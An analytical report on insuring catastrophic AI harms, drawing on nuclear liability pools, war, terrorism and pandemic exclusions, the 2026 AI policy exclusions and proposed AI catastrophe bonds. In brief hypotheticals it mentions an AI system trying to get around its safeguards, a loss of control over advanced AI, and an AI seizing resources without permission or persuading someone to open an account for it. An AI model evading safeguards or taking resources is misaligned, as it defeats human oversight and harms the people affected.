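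The speed at which claims arrive determines how much money insurers need at once. Suppose they had agreed to cover $1 trillion of harm from AI. If the claims arrived evenly over 40 years, insurers would pay $25 billion a year, about 2 percent of American insurers' present surplus. If their investments earned 5 percent a year, they would need only about $430 billion at the start. They could also raise prices along the way, as insurers did while paying asbestos claims. If all the claims arrived within a year or two, they would need nearly the full trillion at the start.

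An insurer has to add the expected cost of a sudden disaster to its reserves as soon as it can estimate that cost, even though lawsuits might delay some of the payments for years. If that pushes its liabilities above its assets, regulators can close it before any victim wins in court.

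## Nuclear power and the limits of private cover

Insurers were more careful with nuclear power than with asbestos manufacturers, which they covered for decades without knowing how much they could lose. When American companies began planning reactors in the 1950s, insurers excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary policies and jointly offered separate cover up to a fixed sum that they could afford to lose. The worst accident could cost over a hundred times as much, so Congress had to decide who would bear the rest.

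### How insurers limited their losses

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors. Butler recalls in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* that these companies soon asked insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover. A $10 million policy was then a major undertaking, and Butler guessed that the world's insurers together would have sold one customer no more than about $20 million.

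The government appointed a group of insurance executives to study the problem. Paulding reports in *Basic Framework of Nuclear Insurance* that the group concluded insurers could cover reactors, but only through pools, in which many companies each take a share of every risk. Insurers set up two liability pools in 1956. By the end of the decade, the pools had 246 members and offered up to $60 million of cover per customer.

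In earlier pools, insurers had kept the customers they liked and passed the rest to the pools, which lost money. Members of the nuclear pools therefore had to insure all their American reactor business through the pool.

Insurers also had to avoid paying more than once for the same accident. Suppose an insurer promised $1 million to the pool and also sold ordinary liability policies to the company that made a reactor's valves and to an airline whose plane might crash into it. One accident could produce claims on all three promises. Insurers therefore began adding a nuclear exclusion to businesses' liability policies in March 1958, and to car and household liability policies in June. Reinsurers added it too, so if an insurer outside the pools left it out, that insurer would probably have had no reinsurance. In exchange, the pools' policies covered anyone who might be liable for an accident,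 including the valve maker and the airline.

The exclusion is still in place. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Nuclear Energy Risks Exclusion* (2025), a standard clause for the London market, excludes losses caused "directly or indirectly" by nuclear energy risks.

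The pools also avoided a problem that asbestos claims later caused for other insurers. *Insurance*, a page by American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that now covers all American reactor sites, describes a single lifetime limit of $500 million per site. Because an operator has one continuous policy, it can't add up the limits from forty years of policies, as some asbestos manufacturers could.

### The Price-Anderson Act

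In 1957 the government published estimates of the harm a large reactor meltdown could cause. As Butler summarises them, such an accident might hurt nobody, or might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Some experts refused to estimate the odds, while others estimated the yearly chance of a serious accident at one reactor at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

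The pools' $60 million would have paid for less than 1 percent of the worst property damage, and companies wouldn't risk their own assets for the rest. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the NRC, describes the law's original terms. The operator of a large reactor had to buy all $60 million of insurance that private companies would sell. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, in return for a fee. Nobody was liable for damage above the $560 million total. If an accident had done $7 billion of damage, the victims would have received 8 cents on the dollar unless Congress voted them more.

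In 1975 Congress began to replace government coverage for nuclear accidents with coverage funded by the industry. If an accident cost more than the operator's insurance would pay, the operators of all large reactors had to share the excess, up to $5 million per reactor. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so the operators' combined share could reach $400 million. Insurance had grown to $160 million, which brought total coverage to $560 million and ended the government's obligation for large reactors.

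Congress has since raised the operators' payments. If an accident did $2 billion of damage today, insurers would pay the first $500 million. The operators would pay the other $1.5 billion, or about $16 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. In a larger accident, they would owe up to $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total from insurers and operators at $15.5 billion, which a 5 percent surcharge could raise to just over $16 billion.

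Operators don't set this money aside in advance, and they can spread their payments over several years. Under the limits in force in 2020, collecting the full amount would have taken nearly seven years. No accident has yet required these payments. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear power station, cost the pools only about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

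Insurers supply about 3 percent of the $15.5 billion. The amount they offer has hardly grown in real terms, since the original $60 million was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars. They have plenty of capital. In 2019 the pool's members had more than $300 billion of surplus, and the $450 million they offered per site was about 0.15 percent of it. They would also have buyers for more cover, because the law makes operators buy as much as insurers will sell. Insurers may see little reason to offer more when operators already have to pay for the next layer of losses.

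### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan put no cap on a nuclear plant operator's liability, but required the operator to have only about $1.1 billion of cover.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant from the grid. Its diesel generators ran for about 40 minutes, until a 45-foot tsunami damaged many of them. The cores of three reactors overheated and melted. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion, including support for evacuees, decontamination, replacement electricity and harm to reputations.

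The required cover was therefore less than 1 percent of the damage. This comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because the victims couldn't claim all of these losses from TEPCO, the plant's owner. But even if they could claim only a tenth, the cover would have paid about 5 percent of their claims.

TEPCO survived because the state intervened. Two months after the accident, the company accepted the government's terms for help paying compensation. A new state-backed body would collect money from Japan's nuclear power companies and could draw on 5 trillion yen of government bonds, then worth about $60 billion. In return, TEPCO had to agree to cut its costs, cooperate with an investigation of its management and set no limit on its compensation payments.

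The table compares the money each country had arranged in advance with the cost of a very bad accident. The costs in the last column measure different things, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

| Scheme | Required cover | Further money arranged in advance | Cost of a very bad accident | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1957 | $60 million | $500 million from the government | $7 billion (worst estimate of property damage) | 8 percent |
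| United States, 2025 | $500 million | $15 billion from reactor operators | $57 billion (highest modelled cost outside the plant) | 27 percent |
| Japan, 2011 | $1.1 billion | None from other operators | More than $200 billion (Fukushima) | Under 1 percent |

Unlimited liability gave TEPCO's victims a legal claim to full compensation, but the company could pay only from its assets, its insurance and whatever the state chose to add. American victims would depend on politicians too, because the $15.5 billion would cover about 8 percent of a $200 billion accident, and Congress has promised to consider paying more without committing to an amount. The main advantage of the American scheme is that operators and insurers already know who owes the first $15.5 billion, whereas Japan had to create a new institution while people were living in shelters.

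Unlimited liability also failed to make TEPCO protect the plant against a large enough tsunami. This fits the judgment-proof model, in which a company ignores losses beyond what it can pay, but it is weak evidence for the model because TEPCO may instead have underestimated the danger. Japan's nuclear rules at the time apparently contained no guidance on tsunamis, so regulators may have made the same mistake.

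### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for copying parts of the American system. The rules would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, by the kind of technical failure, or by whether they involve critical infrastructure or biological weapons. The developer's liability for these events would have four features:

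- It would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless.
- It would fall on the developer alone. Victims couldn't sue the businesses that used its model.
- It would have a cap.
- The developer would have to buy insurance for it.

Placing liability on one company reduces legal costs and lets insurers commit more money, because one accident won't produce claims on many customers' policies. Insurers gave the risk of such multiple claims as their reason for the nuclear exclusion. Placing AI liability on one company would also change who pays, since early court rulings have mostly held the businesses that use AI liable. Those businesses would then have less reason to be careful, although Trout argues that they can do less to prevent accidents as AI systems become more autonomous.

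Compulsory insurance would make even overconfident developers budget for a disaster. Trout argues that this matters because the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the risks.

The cap is harder to justify. Trout argues that liability is always capped in practice, because a company can't pay more than it has. He says lawmakers can therefore improve on this by setting the cap well above what developers could pay and making them insure the difference. He suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care.

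In the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion of assets, $200 billion was also the amount it had to have at stake before a $1 billion precaution was worth taking. But by Trout's own later estimate, a company can buy only about $20 billion of cover. Even if the developer also spent all its assets, $130 billion of a $200 billion liability would go unpaid. Trout expects the government to insure or reinsure whatever private companies can't.

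Lawmakers could instead set the cap at $20 billion, which insurers could cover in full. This would make rich developers less careful. If Anthropic could lose the $122 billion it holds in cash and short-term investments, halving a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion accident would save it $610 million a year. With a $20 billion cap, the same precaution would save at most $100 million a year, whether the company insured itself or bought a policy with a perfectly accurate premium.

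AI developers could also share the cost of one another's accidents, as reactor operators do. But there are far fewer large developers than reactors. If five developers together had to provide $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. They could probably afford that, but the $15 billion would cover only 3 percent of a $500 billion accident.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

A liability cap lets a company keep the profits from a risky activity while victims or taxpayers bear any losses above the cap. Critics of Price-Anderson call this a subsidy, and Butler, who described the insurers' side of the arrangement, accepted that nuclear power would need "some sort of government subsidy or protection". Arceneaux and colleagues say the Act has achieved its aims at negligible cost to the public. That is true of the money spent so far, but free insurance is valuable to a company even if it never has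 an accident.

The estimated size of the subsidy depends on the assumed chance of an accident. The worst modelled accident at the most expensive American site would cost $57 billion, about $41 billion more than the two layers would pay. At a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the expected harm above the cap would be about $410,000 a year for that reactor. At 1 in a billion, the lowest estimate from 1957, it would be about $41 a year.

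But an operator without a cap might have to buy insurance for the extra $41 billion. At the extra return of 6 percent used earlier, the capital behind that insurance would cost $2.5 billion a year. Even if the cost were split among all 95 reactors, each reactor's share would be about $26 million a year, over 60 times the expected harm in the first estimate. For comparison, the average premium for the $500 million policy at a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025.

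Whichever figure is right, Congress meant the subsidy to bring companies into nuclear power. Utilities and equipment makers told it repeatedly that they probably wouldn't take part without a limit on their liability. AI developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars without one. Trout gives other reasons for a cap, including affordable premiums and the wider benefits of AI. But a government that offered developers the same protection would be subsidizing something they already do, unless it required insurance and inspections in return.

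### Whether insurers made reactors safer

Trout's main reply is that nuclear insurers have acted as useful private regulators. The American pool sends engineers to inspect reactors and can add a surcharge to the premium based on what they find. Trout cites evidence that these surcharges track both the NRC's reports and a private safety index kept by the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

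Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. The leading government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual events found that the insurers had been closer. That may be partly because insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure, but even if this made their estimate too cautious, it was still more useful than the report's overconfident one.

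This is good evidence that inspectors can tell safer reactors from more dangerous ones, but weaker evidence that insurance made any of them safer. A surcharge on a premium of about $1 million a year is a small cost for a power station, and a reactor's size and location usually affect its premium more than its safety record does. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants and tightening its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from insurers.

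The industry's inspection body may have had more influence. Reactor operators own a mutual insurer that requires its members to join the inspection body. When one utility's managers ignored warnings from the inspection body, it took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Operators had reason to accept this pressure because an accident at any plant could damage public trust in all of them and, after 1975, cost each of them money.

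AI developers would face similar shared costs under a joint scheme. But they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they might resist inspectors who also worked for their rivals. This is one reason Trout wants the insurance to be compulsory. He doesn't claim it could replace government regulation.

### Reactors and AI systems

Reactors are easier to insure than AI systems in several ways. The United States has fewer than a hundred, and each stays in one place and changes little from one year to the next. The insurer knows how many people live nearby and what their property is worth. An AI developer, by contrast, can change its model the day after an inspection, and customers or thieves can run copies anywhere.

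Engineers can also estimate the chance of a meltdown without waiting for one. Suppose a plant loses its grid connection once in 100 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 100, and its batteries fail one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. At Fukushima they weren't independent, because the same tsunami damaged both generators and batteries. Even the best reactor models can therefore be badly wrong. The safeguards on an AI system may also fail together if an attacker finds a weakness they share. Engineers know what a generator is supposed to do and how often generators break down, but nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI system that is trying to get around its safeguards.

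The worst nuclear accident would be terrible, but the damage would be limited because a reactor holds a limited amount of fuel and most of the harm falls on the surrounding region. Fukushima cost several times more than the worst accident in the American models, but it didn't threaten the survival of Japan. A virus designed with AI could spread to every country, and some experts think a loss of control over advanced AI could kill everyone.

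Private insurers could still copy the nuclear pools. These had no loss history, and expert estimates of the odds of an accident differed by a factor of 10,000. The pools could sell cover because it had a fixed limit, which is consistent with Berliner's argument. A government that promised to pay for everything above that limit would have no cap on its own losses.

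## War, terrorism and pandemics as excluded perils, and the new AI exclusions

Insurers excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies before they had to pay for a large one. They did the same with war on land in the 1930s. They covered terrorism, however, until the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost them more than any earlier disaster. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI. Insurers later sold war and terrorism cover separately, though they have sold very little cover against pandemics, so an exclusion doesn't prove that a danger is uninsurable.

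### War on land and at sea

By the mid-1930s, bombers could burn down much of a city in a few nights. A fire insurer with policies on 10,000 London buildings normally expected a few fires a year, but air raids might destroy thousands of those buildings at once. In 1937, Lloyd's and the British insurance companies agreed to stop covering war damage to property on land. They acted together because an insurer that excluded war on its own might have lost customers to its competitors.

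Insurers continued to cover ships and cargo against war, but agreed to cover cargo only while it was on the water, because a bombed port might contain the cargo of fifty ships, while an attack at sea rarely sinks many. Governments took over much of the risk on land. Britain made property owners contribute to a state compensation scheme from 1941, and the United States set up its own war damage insurer the following year.

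Shipowners can still buy war cover, but insurers can cancel it or raise the price at short notice. CSIS reports that insurers withdrew liability cover for war risks in the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, and that this withdrawal made the passage too great a financial risk for shipowners. Marine war policies also commonly end automatically if war breaks out between any two of Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China, so shipowners generally can't insure against a world war.

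### Merck's claim for the NotPetya cyberattack

Insurers can't be sure an exclusion will work until a court interprets it. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It disabled tens of thousands of computers at the American drug maker Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

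A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges thought the exclusion required some kind of military action, and that an attack on a civilian company through its accounting software didn't qualify. The first judge added that insurers had known about state-backed cyberattacks for years and could have changed the wording. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

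Trout puts the insured losses from NotPetya at $3 billion and treats the attack as evidence that insurers can price catastrophic cyber risk. American cyber insurers' losses in 2017 were only 32.4 percent of their premiums, but that figure covers only cyber policies. Merck claimed under property policies, and its claim alone equaled nearly half of the $3 billion, so much of the cost probably fell on insurers that had never charged for cyberattacks.

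In August 2022, Lloyd's required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. The exclusion applies to attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself, even if they don't count as war. Insurers also have to specify in each policy how they and the customer will decide whether a state was responsible. An insurer may still have to pay if a government's hackers steal one company's data, but it won't have to if they shut down a country's banks and hospitals.

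### Terrorism cover after September 11

Before September 11, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing this practice. Trout puts insured losses from September 11 at $32.5 billion, about 40 percent of the roughly $80 billion total cost at 2001 prices.

After the attacks, insurers and reinsurers, which had lost much of their capital, quickly excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

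Many bank loans required borrowers to have insurance they could no longer buy. Trout and colleagues say this grounded airlines and stalled construction. However, they attribute most of the economic loss to frightened consumers, so it is hard to tell how much the missing insurance added. Congress restored the market in 2002 by creating the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, a form of federal reinsurance, and requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover.

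Insurers also fought the World Trade Center's leaseholder over whether the attacks counted as one event or two. The leaseholder had about $3.5 billion of cover per event and argued for two, because two planes had hit two towers. Juries decided differently for different insurers because their contracts were worded differently.

AI claims could also raise the question of whether many losses count as one event. Suppose a model gives 10,000 patients the same wrong dose, and the hospital's policy pays up to $1 million per event. The insurer would owe at most $1 million if the mistake counts as one event, but could owe up to $10 billion if each patient counts as a separate event and the policy has no total limit. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies settle this in advance, for example by stating whether errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

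### The business losses of 2020

The SARS virus killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003 and emptied hotels across much of Asia. In 2006, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, drafted an exclusion for losses caused by viruses and bacteria. Many insurers added it to their commercial property policies. These policies often include business interruption cover, which replaces the income a company loses when, for example, a fire closes its shop.

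In 2020, governments closed businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association estimated that American businesses with 100 or fewer employees were losing $255 billion to $431 billion a month. The country's property and casualty insurers then had a surplus of about $800 billion, so paying for these losses would have exhausted it in two to three months.

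The Association represents insurers, and some legislators wanted to make them pay regardless of what their policies said, so it had a reason to emphasise high figures. But even if the true losses were only a quarter as large, they would have exhausted the surplus in about a year. American courts mostly ruled for the insurers. Many of the businesses that sued had policies without a virus exclusion, but judges generally held that a government order to close was not the physical loss or damage the policies required.

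Some British insurers did have to pay, because their policies covered losses caused by an outbreak of disease near the business, often within 25 miles. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case against eight of them to settle what such wordings meant. The insurers argued that the government would have closed the businesses even without any cases nearby. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2021. It treated every known case in the country as a cause of the national lockdown, so a single case within 25 miles could be enough for a claim, even though the insurers had priced the cover for local outbreaks.

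Life insurers coped with COVID-19 much better. Trout explains that they had long used models of epidemics, and that European capital rules already required them to plan for one. Cyber insurers had not expected a pandemic to affect them, and their claims rose sharply when criminals exploited the rush to remote work. Trout concludes that insurers can usually price dangers they have identified, even when the odds are uncertain, but fail badly with dangers they haven't considered. The life insurers' success is limited evidence for this, because COVID-19 mostly killed older people, and a virus that killed many people of working age would have been a harder test.

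### The AI exclusions of 2026

Ordinary insurance policies came to cover AI risks much as they had covered terrorism, without insurers charging for them. This worries insurers because, as *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains, a badly adjusted AI inspection system could approve a whole production run of faulty goods before anyone noticed, turning what might have been one claim into thousands.

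ISO published its AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms that insurers can add to liability policies:

- CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
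- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate type of policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 35 08, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". Trout and colleagues find the definition workable for an exclusion, but point out that it treats a chatbot that only answers questions the same as an agent that can move money. It may also be unclear whether Lyons's inspection system creates "responses" when it sorts good parts from bad ones. If it doesn't, the exclusion wouldn't apply to the accident he uses to explain why it's needed.

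Insurers can use these forms or write their own. CSIS cites a filing by the insurer W.R. Berkley that would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, Berkley could refuse a claim because the person suing alleged that AI was used, even if it wasn't. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion is for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits.

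CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests from large insurers, according to the news site The Information. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. PYMNTS also cites an estimate that about 82 percent of American property and casualty policies use ISO's wording, so the exclusions could spread quickly.

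Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports a later count by an insurance marketplace, which had found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in state filings by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. Each record covers one state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states would create about 40 of them. The counts don't show how many customers have lost cover.

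The approval rate also doesn't show this, because an insurer with approval to exclude AI can still cover it. AIG has obtained permission but says it has no plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurers haven't agreed to act together, as British insurers did in 1937, so some may keep covering AI for fear of losing customers.

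### What critics object to

Excluding everything connected with AI could leave companies without cover for ordinary accidents. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor that uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later injury, the broadest exclusion form might remove cover for the whole claim.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, thinks many AI risks are versions of old ones and that insurers won't be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026). Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to check the drawings for a balcony and overlooks its mistake, and the balcony collapses and injures people. A general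 liability policy might cover the engineer's oversight but exclude the AI's error, although both caused the same injuries.

Insurers may also each narrow a different kind of policy. The law firm Fenwick warns that companies may then have no single policy that covers the whole loss. The engineer's general liability insurer might call the collapse a professional mistake and refuse the claim, while the professional liability insurer refuses it because AI was involved.

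Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that without them insurers might refuse to insure some customers at all. With them, a factory that uses AI in its design office could still keep its cover for forklift accidents. Lam's employer, Verisk, owns ISO and has an interest in defending ISO's forms, just as Marsh has an interest in arguing for policies its clients will want to buy. Both arguments could be right, because an exclusion can keep ordinary insurance available while making some claims harder to settle.

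Courts haven't yet decided how far the AI exclusions reach. The Merck and British pandemic cases suggest that insurers may have to pay for some losses they thought they had excluded or never covered. Instead of excluding AI losses, some British insurers are adding explicit cover for them to their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

### Catastrophes that older exclusions already covered

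Many of the worst AI disasters would fall under the war, nuclear and infrastructure exclusions already in developers' policies. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers had excluded state-backed attacks and set low limits for some catastrophes. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that ISO's January 2026 changes also included an updated war exclusion for general liability policies.

The table gives typical cases. Actual policies vary, and one disaster may lead to claims on several kinds of policy.

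| AI disaster | Older exclusions that may apply | What a new AI exclusion could add |
|---|---|---|
| A government uses AI to shut down another country's banks | War and state-backed cyberattacks | Little |
| Criminals use AI to black out a region | Failure of critical infrastructure | Some claims for injuries and damaged property |
| An AI-designed virus spreads worldwide | Viruses, for the income of closed businesses | Injury claims against the developer |
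| An AI error causes a reactor accident | Nuclear accidents | Almost nothing |
| One faulty model leads to thousands of defective products | Usually none | Most claims for injuries and damaged property |

The new exclusions therefore make the most difference to accidents that an insurer might otherwise have covered. An Aon analysis, which CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association's 2025 report, indirectly supports this. It compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That figure exaggerates the gap, because it includes combinations no one would expect to be covered, such as patent infringement under insurance for employment disputes. But the few combinations marked as available include injuries and property damage under general liability policies, and CG 40 47 now lets insurers remove that coverage.

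The new AI exclusions change developers' incentives to prevent the worst disasters less than the headlines suggest, because the older exclusions already gave insurers little reason to charge more for a riskier model.

### Whether an excluded risk is uninsurable

An insurer may exclude a danger because it can't afford the loss, because it doesn't know what to charge, or because it wants to sell the cover separately. We can't tell which from the exclusion alone. Insurers removed cover for cyberattacks from many ordinary policies while building a profitable market in cyber insurance, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the AI cover they lose. But the marketplace's report found no standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer that would replace the AI cover contractors are losing.

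The fact that insurers cover a risk does not prove that it is insurable. Ordinary American policies covered terrorism until 2001 because insurers had failed to consider how large an attack could be.

A few insurers sold pandemic cover before COVID-19. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis tournament had a policy that paid out when they cancelled the 2020 event. Munich Re and Marsh launched a policy in 2018 to replace income that businesses lost in an epidemic, but found almost no buyers. After COVID-19, more businesses wanted such cover, but insurers were unwilling to provide much of it.

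The biggest difference between terrorism and a pandemic is how many policyholders lose money at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each. If an attack closes ten of them, the insurer owes $10 million, or $10,000 for each business in the pool. If a pandemic closes all 1,000, the insurer owes $1 billion, or $1 million for each business, and there are no unaffected businesses whose premiums could help pay the claims.

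Insurers can sell war cover for ships partly because tension often builds before a war and owners can tell them where their ships are going. The insurers can then charge more for a dangerous voyage or cancel the cover before many ships sail. In early 2020, by contrast, business interruption insurers had usually promised cover for a full year and couldn't withdraw it when the coronavirus appeared.

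Demand and government support also mattered. Banks required terrorism cover before they would lend, so property owners had to buy it. The government took on most of the risk of the largest attacks. Few lenders required pandemic cover. A 2020 bill in Congress would have created federal reinsurance for pandemics, modelled on the terrorism scheme, but it never became law. The main insurance trade associations preferred a plan in which the government would bear the whole loss and insurers would only help run the plan. Federal reinsurance was enough to bring private insurers back to terrorism cover, but the associations' preference suggests that it might not have been enough for pandemics.

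AI has some features of war, terrorism and pandemics. A contractor's mistaken estimate affects one building, so insurers can pool such errors across many customers. Demand should also be strong, because companies often refuse to work with uninsured suppliers. Insurers will probably cover these losses again at a price, as they did with cyber losses. If insurers keep selling yearly policies while developers release new models every few months, the policies will need to let insurers change the price when a customer changes its model.

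A defect in a widely used model resembles a pandemic because it could affect most of an insurer's AI customers on the same day. A right to cancel cover at a week's notice would be little help if the damage took only an hour. Insurers could still sell policies with low limits, but they would need someone else to pay for the largest losses. The United States has no federal reinsurance for AI. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a scheme but introduce it in stages.

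Even if every insurer dropped its AI exclusion, an AI-designed virus that spread worldwide would still be a pandemic, and its victims would lack cover as businesses did in 2020.

War and terrorism cover has returned, but it often leaves out the most extreme events, so its return is limited evidence that the worst AI disasters could be insured. Shipowners still can't insure against a war between the great powers, and many American terrorism policies exclude attacks with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

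## AI catastrophe bonds and losses that also hit insurers' investments

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds to investors outside the insurance industry, who might cover some of the AI losses that insurers exclude. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could gain from such a market, and Gabriel Weil is a law professor who studies liability. Their bonds would keep the money for victims in safe assets. Ordinary insurance lacks this protection, so an AI disaster could reduce the value of an insurer's investments just as the claims arrive.

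### How the bond would work

A developer that wanted $100 million of cover would set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to hold investors' money and pay it out under the bond's terms. Investors would buy $100 million of bonds from this company, which would keep their money as collateral in safe assets that it could sell quickly, such as short-term government debt. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium.

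If a disaster met the contract's conditions, known as the trigger, the special company would use some or all of the collateral to pay for the harm. The investors would get back whatever was left when the bond expired.

The coupon would include a surcharge, which would be higher for developers with worse safety grades. Independent assessors would grade developers on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", drawing on tests for dangerous abilities from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would also have to publish information about their risks and accept outside audits, because investors couldn't otherwise judge the price. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover to get a licence.

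### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year. A bond with a 1-in-50 yearly chance of losing everything would fit this assumption. Investors want more than their expected loss, so the developer also pays them that loss multiplied by a "risk multiple". Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. Reti and Weil choose 4 to 6 for AI because the odds are so uncertain. The yearly payment, as a share of the cover, is then between

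2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%.

Reti and Weil think five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. That would support about $357 million of cover if the yearly cost is 14 percent of the cover, and $500 million if it is 10 percent. They round this to a range of $350 million to $500 million.

Each developer's share would be $70 million to $100 million, well below the $300 million of insurance that OpenAI reportedly already has. Even if all the collateral went to the victims of a single $100 billion disaster, it would pay for at most 0.5 percent of the harm.

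Reti and Weil present this as a starting point and expect that legal requirements, more participants and growing investor confidence could expand the market to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. That would cover 3 to 5 percent of a $100 billion disaster and cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year at the same rates. Covering the whole disaster would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year. The price might be lower, because such a large disaster is probably rarer than once in 50 years, but investors tend to demand a higher multiple of the expected loss for rarer disasters.

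The 2 percent is a guess. If investors expected to lose 4 percent a year, the payment would double to between 20 and 28 percent, and $50 million would buy only about $180 million to $250 million of cover.

At first, the surcharge would also give developers little reason to become safer. If better safeguards halved a developer's expected loss, its payment would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million, but the largest developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. In a $5 billion market, each of the five developers might pay $100 million to $140 million a year, and halving that would save $50 million to $70 million. A saving of that size might change some decisions, but it is still small compared with the profit from releasing a model before a rival.

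Reti and Weil argue that the bonds would be useful even if nobody bought them, because a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they don't understand the contract or don't trust the safety index. Trout and colleagues, whose report Weil contributed to, warn that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, which limits what bond prices can reveal. They conclude that bonds can't replace standards and audits.

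### Deciding when the bond pays

A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind passes a certain speed, but a measurement that would identify an AI disaster is harder to find. Reti and Weil compare several possible triggers for an AI bond.

| What triggers payment | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders the developer to pay damages | Accuracy | Victims and investors may wait years |
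| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Speed | The event might happen without a disaster, or a disaster without the event |
| Losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of a careless one's accident |

They suggest combining the first two. A measurable event would move the money into escrow, an account that a neutral party controls, and the victims would receive it once a court found the developer liable. This would secure the money early, but the victims would still have to wait for the court.

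A reader commenting on the article asks what it means for an AI to control resources that are in a human's name. Suppose a bond pays when an AI system takes control of $10 million without permission. If the system persuades someone to open a bank account for it, lawyers could argue for years about who controlled the money. If terrorists use the system to design a virus, the system may never control any money, in which case the bond pays nothing.

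In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose similar bonds for the harm that present-day AI systems cause when they behave unpredictably. Each developer would write its own trigger, and investors would demand a higher return if the trigger was poorly defined. This might discourage vague triggers, but not narrow ones. Investors would accept a lower return on a bond that almost never pays victims, and a developer that buys cover only because the law requires it would prefer the cheaper bond. Regulators would therefore need to set the triggers themselves, or at least check them.

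### Wrong-way risk and the crash of 2008

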